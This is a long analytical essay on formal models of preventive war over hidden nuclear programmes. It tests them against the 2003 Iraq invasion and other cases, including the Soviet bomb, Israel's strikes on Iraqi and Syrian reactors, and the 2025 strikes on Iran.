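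Opening up to inspection harms the target, and the deterrer doesn't know how much. Some targets would be so humiliated, at home or in front of other enemies, that they would rather be attacked, so a refusal doesn't prove that a target is secretly arming. Other targets have less to lose and will open up if the danger is great enough.

In the paper's numerical example, the target's payoff is 1 if it builds a bomb and escapes attack, 0.15 if it stays unarmed and at peace, 0.1 if it is attacked while unarmed, and 0 if it builds a bomb and loses it. The deterrer's payoff is 1 from peace with an unarmed target, 0.7 from destroying a bomb, 0.2 from attacking an unarmed target, and 0 if the bomb survives. Nine targets in ten never allow inspection. For the tenth, inspection reduces its payoff by 0.015. The paper works through an accuracy of 0.8, and the same formulas give the other two rows.

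| Accuracy of intelligence (α) | Target builds a bomb | Low-cost target | Attack on an unarmed target that refuses inspection | Attack overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 57% | opens up | 84% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 74% | opens up | 50% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 11% | refuses | 9% | 18% |

At 0.8, the deterrer attacks 37.5 percent of the time even when the target has no bomb and the intelligence system has correctly reported this. So many of the targets that refuse inspection are armed that the deterrer cannot trust a report of "no bomb", which still leaves a 53 percent chance that there is one. The deterrer therefore sometimes attacks despite evidence that the target is unarmed, whereas in the basic model it attacked without evidence.

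The deterrer becomes more cautious once accuracy passes about 0.86. The target then has little hope of hiding a bomb and rarely builds one. The deterrer stops attacking after a report of "no bomb" and sometimes holds back even after a report of "bomb". At 0.9 accuracy, nearly half of the "bomb" reports are false because bombs are so rare. If the target valued an unarmed peace more highly, the deterrer would be this cautious at any level of accuracy.

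Below that point, better intelligence makes building more likely, for the same reason as in Debs and Monteiro's game.

A target that would lose little from inspections allows them when its rival's intelligence is poor and refuses them when that intelligence is good. Accurate intelligence makes an attack on an unarmed target unlikely, so the target has less reason to accept even a small loss to prove it is unarmed. A government that sees its rival co-operate less as its own spying improves could easily conclude, wrongly, that the rival is arming.

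Both sides gain when the deterrer's intelligence improves. As its accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the average payoff rises from about 0.65 to 0.89 for the deterrer and from 0.125 to 0.145 for a target that never allows inspections. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that the target might therefore want to help its enemy's spies, for instance by leaking information.

The result depends on the deterrer wanting to attack only if the target has a bomb. Jelnov and colleagues contrast this with a 2008 model by Baliga and Sjöström, in which the crucial type of deterrer attacks only if the target has no bomb, because it fears retaliation. In that model, the target can bluff by refusing inspection, and greater ambiguity makes it less likely to build a real weapon. Whether secrecy encourages arming thus depends on whether the deterrer thinks it can destroy the weapon safely, which may change from year to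 year as a programme matures.

### Inspectors who learn too much

In Jelnov and colleagues' model, opening up brings a fixed loss and ends the danger of attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider inspections that may increase that danger. An inspector who checks a military base for forbidden weapons also learns how the base is defended. Inspection teams may include spies who recruit informants, help organise a coup or choose targets for air strikes.

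In one model, the target promises not to arm and the deterrer gives it a larger share in return. The target can choose whether to open up. If it stays closed, the deterrer must rely on its own spies and satellites. Opening up raises the detection probability p but may also help the deterrer in a war.

The deal must first make cheating unattractive. Suppose that secret arming costs the target 0.1 per period and succeeds with probability 0.1. Success would be worth 5 more than the punishment for being caught, and the deal saves the two sides 1 altogether, all of which the deterrer can offer as a reward. If we ignore discounting over a single period, the target keeps its promise if

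[0.1 + 0.9p] × 1 ≥ 0.1 × 5 − 0.1.

The left side is the reward times the chance of losing it, either because the arming succeeds and becomes obvious or because the deterrer catches it earlier. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. The condition holds if p is at least one third. If spies alone would catch cheating with probability 0.2, the deal needs inspections.

If inspections revealed nothing but cheating, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, the deterrer would know about cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying one. Less than perfect monitoring would also be enough, though in the earlier example of two patient states, peace required almost perfect detection. Coe and Vaynman reply that the target could supply the missing transparency itself.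 In their view, hidden arming therefore leads to war only if the deterrer cannot promise not to exploit what it learns from inspections.

This promise also faces a commitment problem. The agreement can hold only if the total value of peace is at least as large as the deterrer's best payoff from attacking a target that has opened up plus the target's expected payoff from expelling the inspectors and arming. If each increase in transparency adds a lot to the deterrer's military advantage, inspections thorough enough to reassure the deterrer will also tempt it to attack, so no level of access will satisfy both sides.

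The severity of the conflict depends on the weapon and the country. Plants that produce fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear bomb, are usually large, few and hard to disguise. Turning the material into a weapon is quicker, and the work could take place at many military bases and look like ordinary explosives testing. A ban on production therefore needs less intrusive inspections than a ban on weaponisation. Inspections are also safer for a country with a free press and civilian-owned plants than for one whose government conceals the state of its economy and army.

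Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in the arms control of the last century. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France refused to limit its forces without them. The most successful agreements covered large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. The arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The problem could therefore be large, but fear of inspections may not have been the decisive obstacle to agreement in all of those years.

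### Uncertainty about how much power will shift

Uncertainty about future power can also make states less willing to fight. In most models of preventive war, both sides know exactly how much stronger the rising state will become. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states instead have to estimate future power from past and present capabilities, and they revise their estimates over time. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in models where states foresee the shift perfectly. A sudden jump in one side's power is therefore less dangerous than the older theories imply.

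In the first section's example, B attacks if it expects A's chance of winning to rise by more than 0.28, as it does when a rise from 0.6 to 0.9 is certain. If A's past growth leads B to think that 0.7 and 0.9 are equally likely, the expected rise is only 0.2 and B waits. Only the average matters in this simple calculation, so uncertainty alone does not prevent an attack. If B thought 0.8 and 1.0 equally likely, the expected rise would be 0.3 and it would still attack. A careful estimate can therefore prevent an attack only when it is lower than the feared result, and a state facing an unfamiliar technology may have no past record on which to base one.

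Expectations about future power do seem to affect behaviour. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) estimates states' future strength statistically and finds that a state is more likely to be attacked if its chance of winning a war is expected to rise soon. This is compatible with *Peaceful Uncertainty*, which denies only that such wars are as common as the standard models predict.

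A declining state may also be unsure what its rival wants. Yoder's *The Uncertainty of Decline* challenges the usual view that rivals can learn nothing about a rising state's intentions from its good behaviour. On this view, a hostile state would behave just as well while it was weak, to avoid provoking opposition. The declining state might then attack a rival whose goals are compatible with its own.

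Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, argues that the declining state can avoid this by partly containing its rival from the start. A hostile rising state pretends to be friendly because it hopes to be left alone. If it faces some containment anyway, it gains less by pretending and is more likely to show its hostility early. Suppose half of all rising states are hostile. If all of them pretend, a rising state that co-operates is 50 percent likely to be hostile. If containment leads four fifths of the hostile ones to drop the pretence, the figure falls to 17 percent. Yoder finds that this more credible signal can dissuade the declining state from war even when the coming shift in power is large.

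This helps less against hidden arming, because the declining state has to see whether its rival is co-operating, and a state that arms in secret can appear co-operative. Yoder also finds that preventive war can still be rational when the rising state's goals are known to be incompatible with the declining state's. Debs and Monteiro's target and deterrer are in that position.

### What makes the difference

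Better intelligence protects innocent targets in Debs and Monteiro's model and in Jelnov and colleagues', and it generally protects first-stage programmes in Bas and Coe's. Whether it also reduces the total amount of war depends on how the target responds to being watched. If arming is expensive or the target has something to lose, the target holds back when intelligence is good enough, and the deterrer has less reason to attack. If arming is cheap and the target gains nothing from restraint, it arms anyway, and the main effect of better intelligence is that the deterrer attacks on evidence instead of suspicion.

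The deterrer can change this by rewarding restraint, but only if it can verify that restraint. Verification is easiest when the weapon takes a long time to build, the work happens in a few distinctive places away from the target's other secrets, and the deterrer has time to act after it discovers cheating. If the work is quick, resembles civilian activity and takes place alongside military secrets, the deterrer needs more intrusive inspections, and the target has more reason to refuse them.

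## The invasion of Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro use Iraq as their main example of how fear of hidden arming can lead to war. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, a debate with the political scientist David Lake, Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue that the United States invaded chiefly to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. They say the attacks of 11 September 2001 explain the timing, because the attacks made American leaders more afraid of an Iraqi bomb and less confident of noticing one in time. In their account, Washington wanted proof that Iraq had disarmed, which nobody could supply, and it targeted Iraq rather than North Korea because it expected to lose little in a war against Iraq.

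### From the ceasefire to the inspectors' return

Iraq occupied Kuwait in 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early in 1991. The UN Security Council's Resolution 687 then required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to find and dismantle the nuclear programme and then monitor Iraq's compliance. A UN commission, UNSCOM, dealt with the other weapons. Economic sanctions would remain until Iraq complied.

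Much of what Iraq did next became clear only after the 2003 invasion, when the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. In *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), the group found that Saddam Hussein at first tried to hide the whole nuclear programme, until inspectors forced him to admit it and give up parts of it. Iraq also destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and apparently its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, without telling the inspectors. Its leaders ordered staff to erase all evidence of the biological programme, which later made it very hard to show that the weapons were gone.

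In 1995 Husayn Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, who had overseen his weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had hidden missiles after the Gulf War, but said it had destroyed them by late 1991. The UN could not check this claim at the time, so the admission made the UN more suspicious and led to more intrusive inspections. The Survey Group later found no evidence that Iraq had kept any of the missiles.

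In 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with weapons inspectors. They left in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraqi military sites for four days, and did not return for almost four years. The IAEA (2003) reported that the work it could do in their absence was no substitute for inspections on the ground. Sanctions were weakening too. According to the Survey Group, Iraq raised more than $11 billion outside the UN's controls between the early 1990s and the invasion, and it spent some of this on missiles and on equipment with both civilian and military uses.

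After September 2001 the American government began to threaten Iraq with war. Saddam agreed in September 2002 to readmit inspectors, and in November the Security Council passed Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply. Inspections resumed on 27 November. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director, handled nuclear matters, and the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix led UNMOVIC, the successor to UNSCOM.

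### Less than four months of inspections

Iraq submitted a 12,000-page declaration of its weapons activities on 7 December 2002. The Congressional Research Service (2003) noted that both chief inspectors found it inadequate. According to the UN News report *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003), Blix told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that Iraq had let his teams into every site they wanted to see, with only one delay. But he said it was "not enough to open doors" and complained that Iraq had left many old questions unanswered.

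On 7 March, Blix (2003) said in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* that Iraqi initiatives had accelerated since the end of January. Iraq had destroyed 34 Al Samoud 2 missiles, whose range exceeded the UN limit, and was digging up a site where it said it had destroyed biological bombs in 1991. Intelligence agencies had reported mobile units for making biological weapons, but inspectors looking for them had found food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment.

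Blix was still far from declaring Iraq disarmed. Iraq had handed over few new documents, and only ten of the 38 people his staff had asked for private interviews had accepted on UNMOVIC's terms. Resolution 1441 demanded immediate cooperation, and he said that initiatives taken three or four months later were not immediate. He thought the main remaining tasks would take months.

The nuclear inspectors were more confident. In the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, ElBaradei said the central question was whether Iraq had revived its nuclear programme or tried to. According to *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, a chapter of the later British inquiry into the war, he told the Council on 7 March that there was no sign of resumed nuclear activity since the inspectors left in 1998. He expected to provide an assessment of Iraq's nuclear capabilities soon. He also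 said documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic.

France, Germany and Russia wanted the inspections to continue. According to the United Nations summary of the meeting, other members of the Council insisted that Iraq had not decided to comply and was acting only under the threat of force. The National Security Archive, a research institute, notes that the United States and Britain gave up seeking a second resolution when it became clear that the Council would not approve one. The invasion began on 19 March. On the same day, Blix presented the Council with a draft programme for the remaining work (Blix 2003, *Disarming Iraq*).

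### What the Iraq Survey Group found

According to the CIA, the Iraq Survey Group worked from May 2003 to September 2004 and began with about 1,500 people. It concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had declined ever since. It found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the programme, and no credible signs that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons after 1991. Iraq had apparently abandoned its biological programme in late 1995.

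The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild these capabilities once sanctions ended. His government kept nuclear scientists in related jobs, raised their pay and did not let them leave the country. Two scientists had kept documents and technology for enriching uranium, apparently on their own initiative, because they expected the work to resume. But the government had no written plan for a revival and no staff to prepare one. Saddam's lieutenants inferred his goal from knowing him for a long time and from his occasional remarks.

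The finding about Saddam's intentions is less certain than the finding that Iraq had no active programme. It comes largely from interviews with prisoners who feared prosecution, and interrogators noticed that many blamed people who were dead or had fled. It is also unclear how long Saddam would have waited. The group says he put nuclear ambitions second to ending sanctions, but also that he meant to pursue them gradually regardless of international pressure.

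The invasion of Iraq therefore fits the definition of a mistaken preventive war with respect to nuclear weapons, which matter most to Debs and Monteiro's argument. Iraq was developing missiles that broke UN limits, but this was nowhere near a nuclear programme.

### How the record fits the model

Debs and Monteiro argue that the attacks of September 2001 raised the American government's estimate of E, the effect of arming. A nuclear-armed Saddam would have been safe from any outside attempt to remove him, which already worried American officials before the attacks. Afterwards, they also feared that Iraq would give a bomb to terrorists, although the intelligence for this was weak.

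Debs and Monteiro connect this fear with the "one percent doctrine", the idea attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney that the government must treat an unlikely but catastrophic threat as if it were certain. In their model, a deterrer that has found nothing attacks if it thinks the chance of a secret programme is greater than C/E, where C is the harm it would suffer from a war and E is the harm it would suffer from the weapon. To attack over a 1 percent chance, it must think the weapon would harm it more than a hundred times as much as a war. A government that literally treated small chances as certainties would attack whenever E exceeded C, however unlikely the programme, so it would not be weighing risks as the model assumes.

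The attacks also reduced American confidence in the detection probability, p. The intelligence agencies had failed to prevent a plot inside the United States, so officials had less reason to trust them to find a laboratory in Iraq. The agencies had little information on what Iraq had done since the inspectors left in 1998.

By March 2003, however, inspectors were back in the country. UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity* reports that ElBaradei told the Council in February that intrusive inspections could establish whether a state had a nuclear weapons programme even without its full cooperation. Most of the unanswered questions concerned chemical and biological weapons. The inspectors thus had their most reassuring evidence on nuclear weapons, although it was the fear of a nuclear Iraq that made E so large.

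The cost of preventive war, C, looked small because the coalition had defeated Iraq easily in 1991 and no great power was likely to defend it. But American leaders also believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which should have made war look more dangerous. The Survey Group reports that in 1991 Saddam authorised the use of biological weapons against Israel, Saudi Arabia and American forces, under conditions he did not specify. He also believed that his weapons of mass destruction had deterred the coalition from advancing further. American leaders feared these weapons enough to invade, but evidently did not think they would make C very large.

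What happened after the war strongly supports Debs and Monteiro's claim that Iraq could not prove its innocence. Blix had wanted either the banned weapons, if they existed, or a credible account of what had happened to them. Digging up bomb remains at a site could at best show how many bombs Iraq had destroyed there, not how many it had made. Even after the invasion, when the United States controlled the country and held its leading officials, the Survey Group could not document that Iraq had destroyed all its biological weapons. It thought that fragments of up to 25 bombs might remain undiscovered. RFE/RL reported that the group's head, Charles Duelfer, told the Senate he could not rule out hidden stocks from before the 1991 war, though he thought them unlikely.

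If an occupying army could not establish this with certainty, the inspectors could not have done so in four months. The Congressional Research Service wrote a week before the invasion that judgments of Iraq's compliance might depend less on evidence than on assumptions about how well inspections worked. This fits the model, in which finding nothing never proves that a target is unarmed. No amount of Iraqi cooperation could therefore have satisfied anyone who demanded certainty.

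The model fits the invasion less well in its treatment of evidence, because it leaves out false reports. The American government said that it had found a good deal of evidence, but many of the reports were false, including those of mobile laboratories. The Iraq Survey Group found no chemical weapons activity at the depot that prewar intelligence had most strongly linked to such weapons. Jelnov and colleagues' model fits this part of the record better because it allows for false alarms.

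### Why Iraq and not North Korea

North Korea was arming much more openly. In October 2002 American officials said it had admitted to a secret enrichment programme. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while the United States was preparing to invade Iraq. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Debs and Monteiro attribute the difference to North Korea's conventional weapons, which could have inflicted heavy losses on the United States and its allies in a war, so C was high. The same threat also lowered E. It already limited what the United States could do to North Korea, so the United States would lose less freedom of action if North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. Because E was below C, the model predicts that North Korea would arm without being attacked.

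That is what happened, but the claim that E was small is open to doubt. If the main new danger after 2001 was that a hostile government might give a bomb to terrorists, North Korea was at least as worrying. It already sold weapons abroad, and the Survey Group found that Iraq had been negotiating with North Korean suppliers for better missiles. The comparison is easier to defend if it rests on C alone, since North Korean artillery could reach Seoul.

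Even then, the comparison provides little support for this theory, because almost any theory in which governments avoid very destructive wars predicts the same outcome. It also doesn't test the role of detection, which Debs and Monteiro added to earlier models. A useful test would compare Iraq with a country that the United States could have attacked as easily but observed much better.

### Did both governments deceive themselves?

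Lake thinks bargaining theory misses much of what happened in Iraq, though *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan 2025) credits it with changing how scholars understand war. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, Lake (2010) attributes the important failures of information to self-deluding beliefs in both Washington and Baghdad, rather than to a rival's secrets. He calls for a new theory of war based on how people actually think.

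He objects that information and commitment problems are always present between states, so they cannot explain why the United States attacked Iraq in particular. Debs and Monteiro reply that the severity of these problems varies. They argue that war is more likely when detection is poor and when the feared shift in power is large compared with the cost of preventing it, and that both conditions applied more strongly to Iraq after September 2001.

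In his reply to Debs and Monteiro, Lake questions whether there was any uncertainty, saying that practically everyone in the Bush administration was completely convinced that Iraq was developing banned weapons. If so, they behaved as if they had full information, although they were wrong. How they came to believe it still needs explaining, and the model does not explain it.

This may matter little for the decision to attack, because a deterrer that is 95 percent sure of a programme attacks for the same reason as one just above the threshold. But it matters for the theory, because in equilibrium the deterrer's suspicion matches how often targets really arm. A government that is sure of a programme regardless of what inspectors find will attack an unarmed target no matter how good detection becomes.

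Saddam's behaviour is also puzzling. By autumn 2002 he had strong reason to show that he had no weapons programmes, yet Lake notes that he kept obscuring the facts at least until the inspectors returned. Lake argues that Saddam wanted Iran, and potential rebels among Iraq's Shia majority, to keep suspecting that he had weapons of mass destruction. The Survey Group's findings make this plausible. All the senior Iraqi officials it interviewed regarded Iran as Iraq's main enemy in the region, and Iran was the main reason for Saddam's interest in such weapons. In the terms of Jelnov and colleagues' model, he was a target with much to lose from full openness.

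Debs and Monteiro accept that this may explain Saddam's ambiguity but deny that it caused the war. He had been addressing several audiences for more than a decade without being invaded. They think his strategy was risky rather than irrational. He hoped that Russia or France would prevent an invasion and that, if they failed, American casualties would turn the American public against the war.

Their reply is incomplete because an explanation that relies on a new danger in 2001 can still depend on an older condition. If Saddam had been willing to open everything to inspection in 2001, when he still had time to rebuild some trust, the new American fears might have had less basis. His wish to deter Iran could therefore have been necessary for the war even though it didn't determine when the war came.

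Lake's criticism about costs is harder to answer. The administration defined success as removing Saddam and did not realistically consider what governing Iraq afterwards would involve. Lake suspects this may have been deliberate, since honest estimates would have weakened public support. He also argues that domestic interest groups, which bargaining theory leaves out, helped cause the war.

Debs and Monteiro answer in general terms that misperceptions played a part in the war but were not necessary for it, and so did not really cause it. But their own explanation requires that the expected cost of war be low. If that expectation was itself a misperception, they can dismiss misperception as a cause only if the war would have looked worthwhile at its true cost. In the earlier numerical example, with E at 0.5 and C at 0.1, the deterrer attacks if it thinks the chance of a secret programme is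 above 20 percent. If C were really 0.4, the threshold would be 80 percent.

### Pressure on the intelligence agencies

The political scientist Joshua Rovner, in *Fixing the Facts* (2011), argues that the Bush administration politicised the intelligence on Iraq by pressing the agencies for firmer conclusions than the evidence supported. In his account, it had publicly committed itself to confronting Saddam and needed the agencies' authority to persuade a divided public. Leaked British minutes from July 2002 suggest that this began early. In them, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service reported, after talks in Washington, that officials there now saw military action as inevitable and that intelligence was being fixed around the policy.

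Robert Jervis argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that political pressure was not the decisive cause of the error. Foreign intelligence services whose governments opposed the war made much the same mistake. Iraq had hidden programmes before and was still behaving suspiciously, so analysts naturally inferred that it still had something to hide. Better analysts would have been less certain, but in a passage that Debs and Monteiro quote, Jervis says that they could not responsibly have concluded that the programmes had ceased.

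Only a few of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to halt nuclear work, so few people could have told a spy the truth. PBS (2004), reporting on Duelfer's Senate testimony, adds that the regime had avoided keeping written records. Jervis's view therefore seems persuasive for 2002, but less so for March 2003, when the inspectors' findings gave the agencies good reason to reconsider, especially on nuclear weapons. If the agencies did not reconsider because their political leaders were already committed to war, politicisation mattered even though the original mistake was honest.

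How much the exaggerated intelligence mattered depends on how certain policymakers needed to be. If the administration would have acted on a 1 percent chance, lowering the estimate from 90 percent to 50 percent would not have changed its decision. Members of Congress and the public may have wanted stronger evidence before supporting a war. In that case, the exaggeration could have made an invasion politically possible without changing what the president wanted to do.

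### Motives other than weapons

In 1998 Congress made removing Saddam's government official American policy. In 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said that officials had settled on weapons as the core reason for war because it was the one reason everyone could agree on. Ahsan Butt, in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* (2019), argues that the main purpose was to demonstrate American power after the attacks of 2001, because a quick victory over a well-known enemy would show other states the consequences of defiance. His account explains both the timing and the choice of a weak target without reference to p.

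Debs and Monteiro would answer that the fear of Iraqi weapons was sincere and produced broad support for the war. They also say that their kind of theory takes preferences as given rather than explaining them. The other motives can still fit into the model. Suppose that removing Saddam is worth 0.08 to the deterrer for reasons unrelated to weapons, with E still at 0.5 and C at 0.1. Subtracting this benefit from C leaves 0.02, so the deterrer attacks if it thinks the chance of a secret programme is above 4 percent instead of 20.

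If removing him is worth more than 0.1, the deterrer attacks even if it knows the target is unarmed. The war would then have nothing to do with hidden arming, although the attacker might still use it as a justification.

### Why inspections did not stop the war

Spaniel, then a doctoral candidate in political science, raised another objection in 2013, arguing from Saddam's late cooperation that imperfect information cannot explain the invasion. A deterrer that cannot see whether its rival is arming can still persuade the rival not to arm by offering most of what it would gain from the weapon. The offer can be smaller than the full gain because the rival also saves the cost of arming, k. In the numerical example, the rival would gain 0.5 from the weapon and arming costs 0.05, so the deterrer would have to offer 0.45. It would rather fight, since a war costs it only 0.1.

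Inspectors can change this calculation without seeing everything. They make the cheapest and most likely places to build a weapon unusable, so a target that still wants one has to work in more difficult and expensive places. If k rises to 0.4, an offer worth 0.1 is enough, and at any higher k the deterrer prefers a deal to war. The target's promise becomes believable because it no longer gains by breaking it. Spaniel points out that the target may benefit too, since without inspectors it would face a risk of war instead of receiving an offer.

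Spaniel thinks that Debs and Monteiro's logic described Iraq until early 2003. The United States had responded to earlier violations with occasional air strikes, so Saddam could reasonably continue to bluff Iran. The arrival of 100,000 American troops in Kuwait showed that the new threat was serious. Saddam then began to cooperate, and Blix later recalled that Iraqi officials had become almost frantic to provide material. Spaniel argues that if uncertainty had been the problem, this was the time to negotiate, but the United States ignored the change and invaded the next month.

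In reply, Debs and Monteiro note that Spaniel's evidence comes from a memoir and that Blix's reports at the time were ambiguous. Blix's remarks on chemical and biological weapons were indeed ambiguous, but the IAEA's on nuclear weapons were much less so. Debs and Monteiro also say that Spaniel offers no evidence that Washington had perfect information about Iraq's weapons programmes, and that he accepts that inspectors cannot provide such information.

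They also argue, more boldly, that even if Washington had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no weapons programmes, its doubts about detecting future attempts to arm might have been enough to cause war. This makes sense in the version of their model with many periods, where an attack also prevents the target from arming for some time afterwards. The worry had some basis, since the Survey Group concluded that Saddam hoped to rebuild his weapons after sanctions ended.

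Blix reminded the Council that monitoring would continue after Iraq had disarmed, so that inspectors could raise the alarm if any programme revived. But the monitoring might not have lasted. Saddam had ended cooperation once already, and Blix attributed the inspectors' good access partly to outside pressure. The United States could not keep an invasion force in Kuwait for years, and if it withdrew, Saddam might obstruct the inspectors again. In that case, inspections could have made arming harder for a few months without making a longer-term promise not to arm believable.

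The United States also had a commitment problem, because its official policy was to remove Saddam. He could not be confident that full disclosure would save him, and Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that it might help an invader. American press reports in 1999 had described how intelligence agencies used UNSCOM to spy on his security forces. The administration might have tested whether Saddam would cooperate fully by clearly offering to leave him in power if he disarmed, but it did not make an offer that he had much reason to trust.

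### What would make Iraq support the theory

Debs and Monteiro claim only to have shown why the war became more likely, not to have predicted it after the fact. Lake notes that their theory is based on the Iraq case, so its reasonably good fit with that case cannot count as an independent test. The case does show that a powerful state can attack a weaker one over a nuclear programme that does not exist, and that the weaker state may have no way to prove that it has none.

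If hidden arming caused the war, then, among other things, American leaders must have been willing to leave Saddam in power provided they could trust inspectors to give early warning of any new programme. Records of officials changing their plans in response to the inspections would support this, but the British minutes of July 2002 count against it.

The war would also have to have been worth the expected losses and expense, including those of governing Iraq, on a reasonable estimate made at the time. If only a careless or dishonest estimate made the war look worthwhile, Lake is right that the explanation must include how the administration formed its beliefs.

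Finally, for the theory to fit, Saddam's decision not to arm must have depended on the danger of being caught. The Survey Group attributes his restraint on chemical weapons to his wish to end sanctions or make them ineffective, or to his fear of attack if the weapons were discovered. Both motives are consistent with the theory. But in the basic model the target risks only an attack and the cost of the weapon, while Saddam also risked losing his progress against sanctions. He therefore had a reason to remain unarmed even without a threat of invasion.

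Even if all this were true, the Iraq case would not establish that better detection makes war less likely. In the earlier example, a single mistaken war could occur at any detection probability below 0.9. Testing the effect of detection requires comparing cases in which the stakes and the expected losses from attacking were similar, but some governments could see their rivals' programmes more clearly than others.

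## Evidence beyond Iraq: other nuclear programmes, statistics and experiments

No two nuclear programmes have differed only in how easily a rival could see them, so historical cases cannot cleanly isolate the effect of better detection. Four cases besides Iraq are still useful because rival states knew very different things about the programmes they feared.

| Programme | What the deterrer knew | How far along it was | Likely cost of an attack | What happened |
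|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Work was under way, but the sites were mostly unknown | Much closer to a bomb than Washington thought | A new war in Europe | No attack; first test in August 1949 |
| Iraq, 1981 | The site of a reactor supplied by France | Reactor not yet running | One air raid against a country already at war with Iran | Israel destroyed the reactor |
| Syria, 2007 | The site of a secret reactor, but no sign of a plant for making bomb material from its fuel | Reactor not yet running | One air raid, with some risk of a wider war | Israel destroyed the reactor |
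| Iran, 2025 | The main enrichment plants and the size of the uranium stock, but not whether Iran would build a bomb | Uranium close to weapons grade | Missile attacks on Israel and American bases | Israel and the United States bombed the main sites |

### The Soviet bomb

American leaders had little doubt after 1945 that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb, but they underestimated how quickly it would succeed. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, US intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Leslie Groves, the general who had directed the American project, predicted it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never build one.

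American intelligence had done much better against Nazi Germany. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, reports the historian Vince Houghton's view that this was because Groves had central control of the effort against Germany, while the later effort against the Soviet Union was less centralised. If Houghton is right, the detection probability p depends partly on how the deterrer organises its spying. But Allied armies were also overrunning Germany and could capture its scientists and laboratories, which was impossible in the Soviet Union.

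In Debs and Monteiro's basic model, a deterrer that detects a programme can also stop it. The Americans knew about the Soviet programme but had little idea where its main plants were, and their U-2 spy planes did not fly over the Soviet Union until 1956. If an attack stops the programme with probability s, a deterrer certain that its rival is arming attacks when s × E exceeds C. With E at 0.5, it needs a better than one-in-five chance of success if C is 0.1, and better than four in five if C is 0.4. For the United States in the late 1940s, s was low and C was very high, since a preventive war would have meant fighting the Soviet army in Europe just after a world war.

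The mistaken forecasts also gave Washington a reason to wait. They cannot fully explain its restraint, because the United States did not attack after the first Soviet test either, when the Soviet arsenal was still tiny and some Americans were calling for preventive war.

### Israel's raids on unfinished reactors

Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in June 1981 and a reactor in eastern Syria in September 2007. Bas and Coe place both programmes in the first stage, because each country was relying on an unfinished reactor. In their theory, a deterrer leaves a first-stage programme alone because it can still attack later.

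That reasoning assumes that attacking later is no worse for the deterrer than attacking early. But a running reactor contains highly radioactive material, which an airstrike could scatter. The Israeli government cited this danger to the people of Baghdad as a reason for striking Osiraq before it started up. Suppose a deterrer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a reactor will lead to a nuclear weapon, which would mean a loss of 0.5 for the deterrer. Its expected loss if it does not attack is 0.2. If attacking means a loss of 0.1 before the reactor starts and 0.3 afterwards, only the early attack is worthwhile. The deterrer may therefore attack while the weapon is still years away.

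In the Syrian case, two governments made opposite decisions on similar evidence. Bas and Coe date the American discovery of the site to 2005. By 2007 American intelligence had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because it had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel. President George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb the site, and Israel bombed it alone. A Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel far more than the United States, so Israel had a lower threshold, C/E, for attacking on suspicion. If both governments put the chance of a Syrian weapons programme at 40 percent, thresholds of 50 percent for the United States and 20 percent for Israel would be enough to explain why only Israel attacked.

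Syria did not retaliate and apparently never rebuilt the reactor. Iraq, however, turned to enriching uranium in secret. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that the IAEA's routine inspections, called safeguards, largely missed this programme until 1991. Bas and Coe assume in their data that Iraq would have acquired nuclear weapons without the Gulf War.

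Debs and Monteiro's version with many periods assumes that an attack does not change p. Iraq's programme became harder to see after it was attacked, although Iraq might have chosen secrecy anyway. If an attack lowered p from 0.9 to 0.6, the chance of war in the numerical example would rise from zero to 81 percent once the target could arm again.

Osiraq was also under IAEA safeguards when Israel bombed it. The same is true of many of the programmes Fuhrmann covers in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. In Jelnov and colleagues' model, a target that opens up fully is safe from attack, but routine inspections of declared sites provide much less than full openness, and a target can expel the inspectors once it has what it needs.

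### Iran: the uranium and the intention

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States attacked the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan.

Before the war, inspectors could measure Iran's uranium but could not determine what Iran intended to do with it. The IAEA estimated that on the day Israel attacked, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 5 percent or less, and bombs typically use about 90 percent. By the IAEA's measure, about 42 kilograms at 60 percent is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten.

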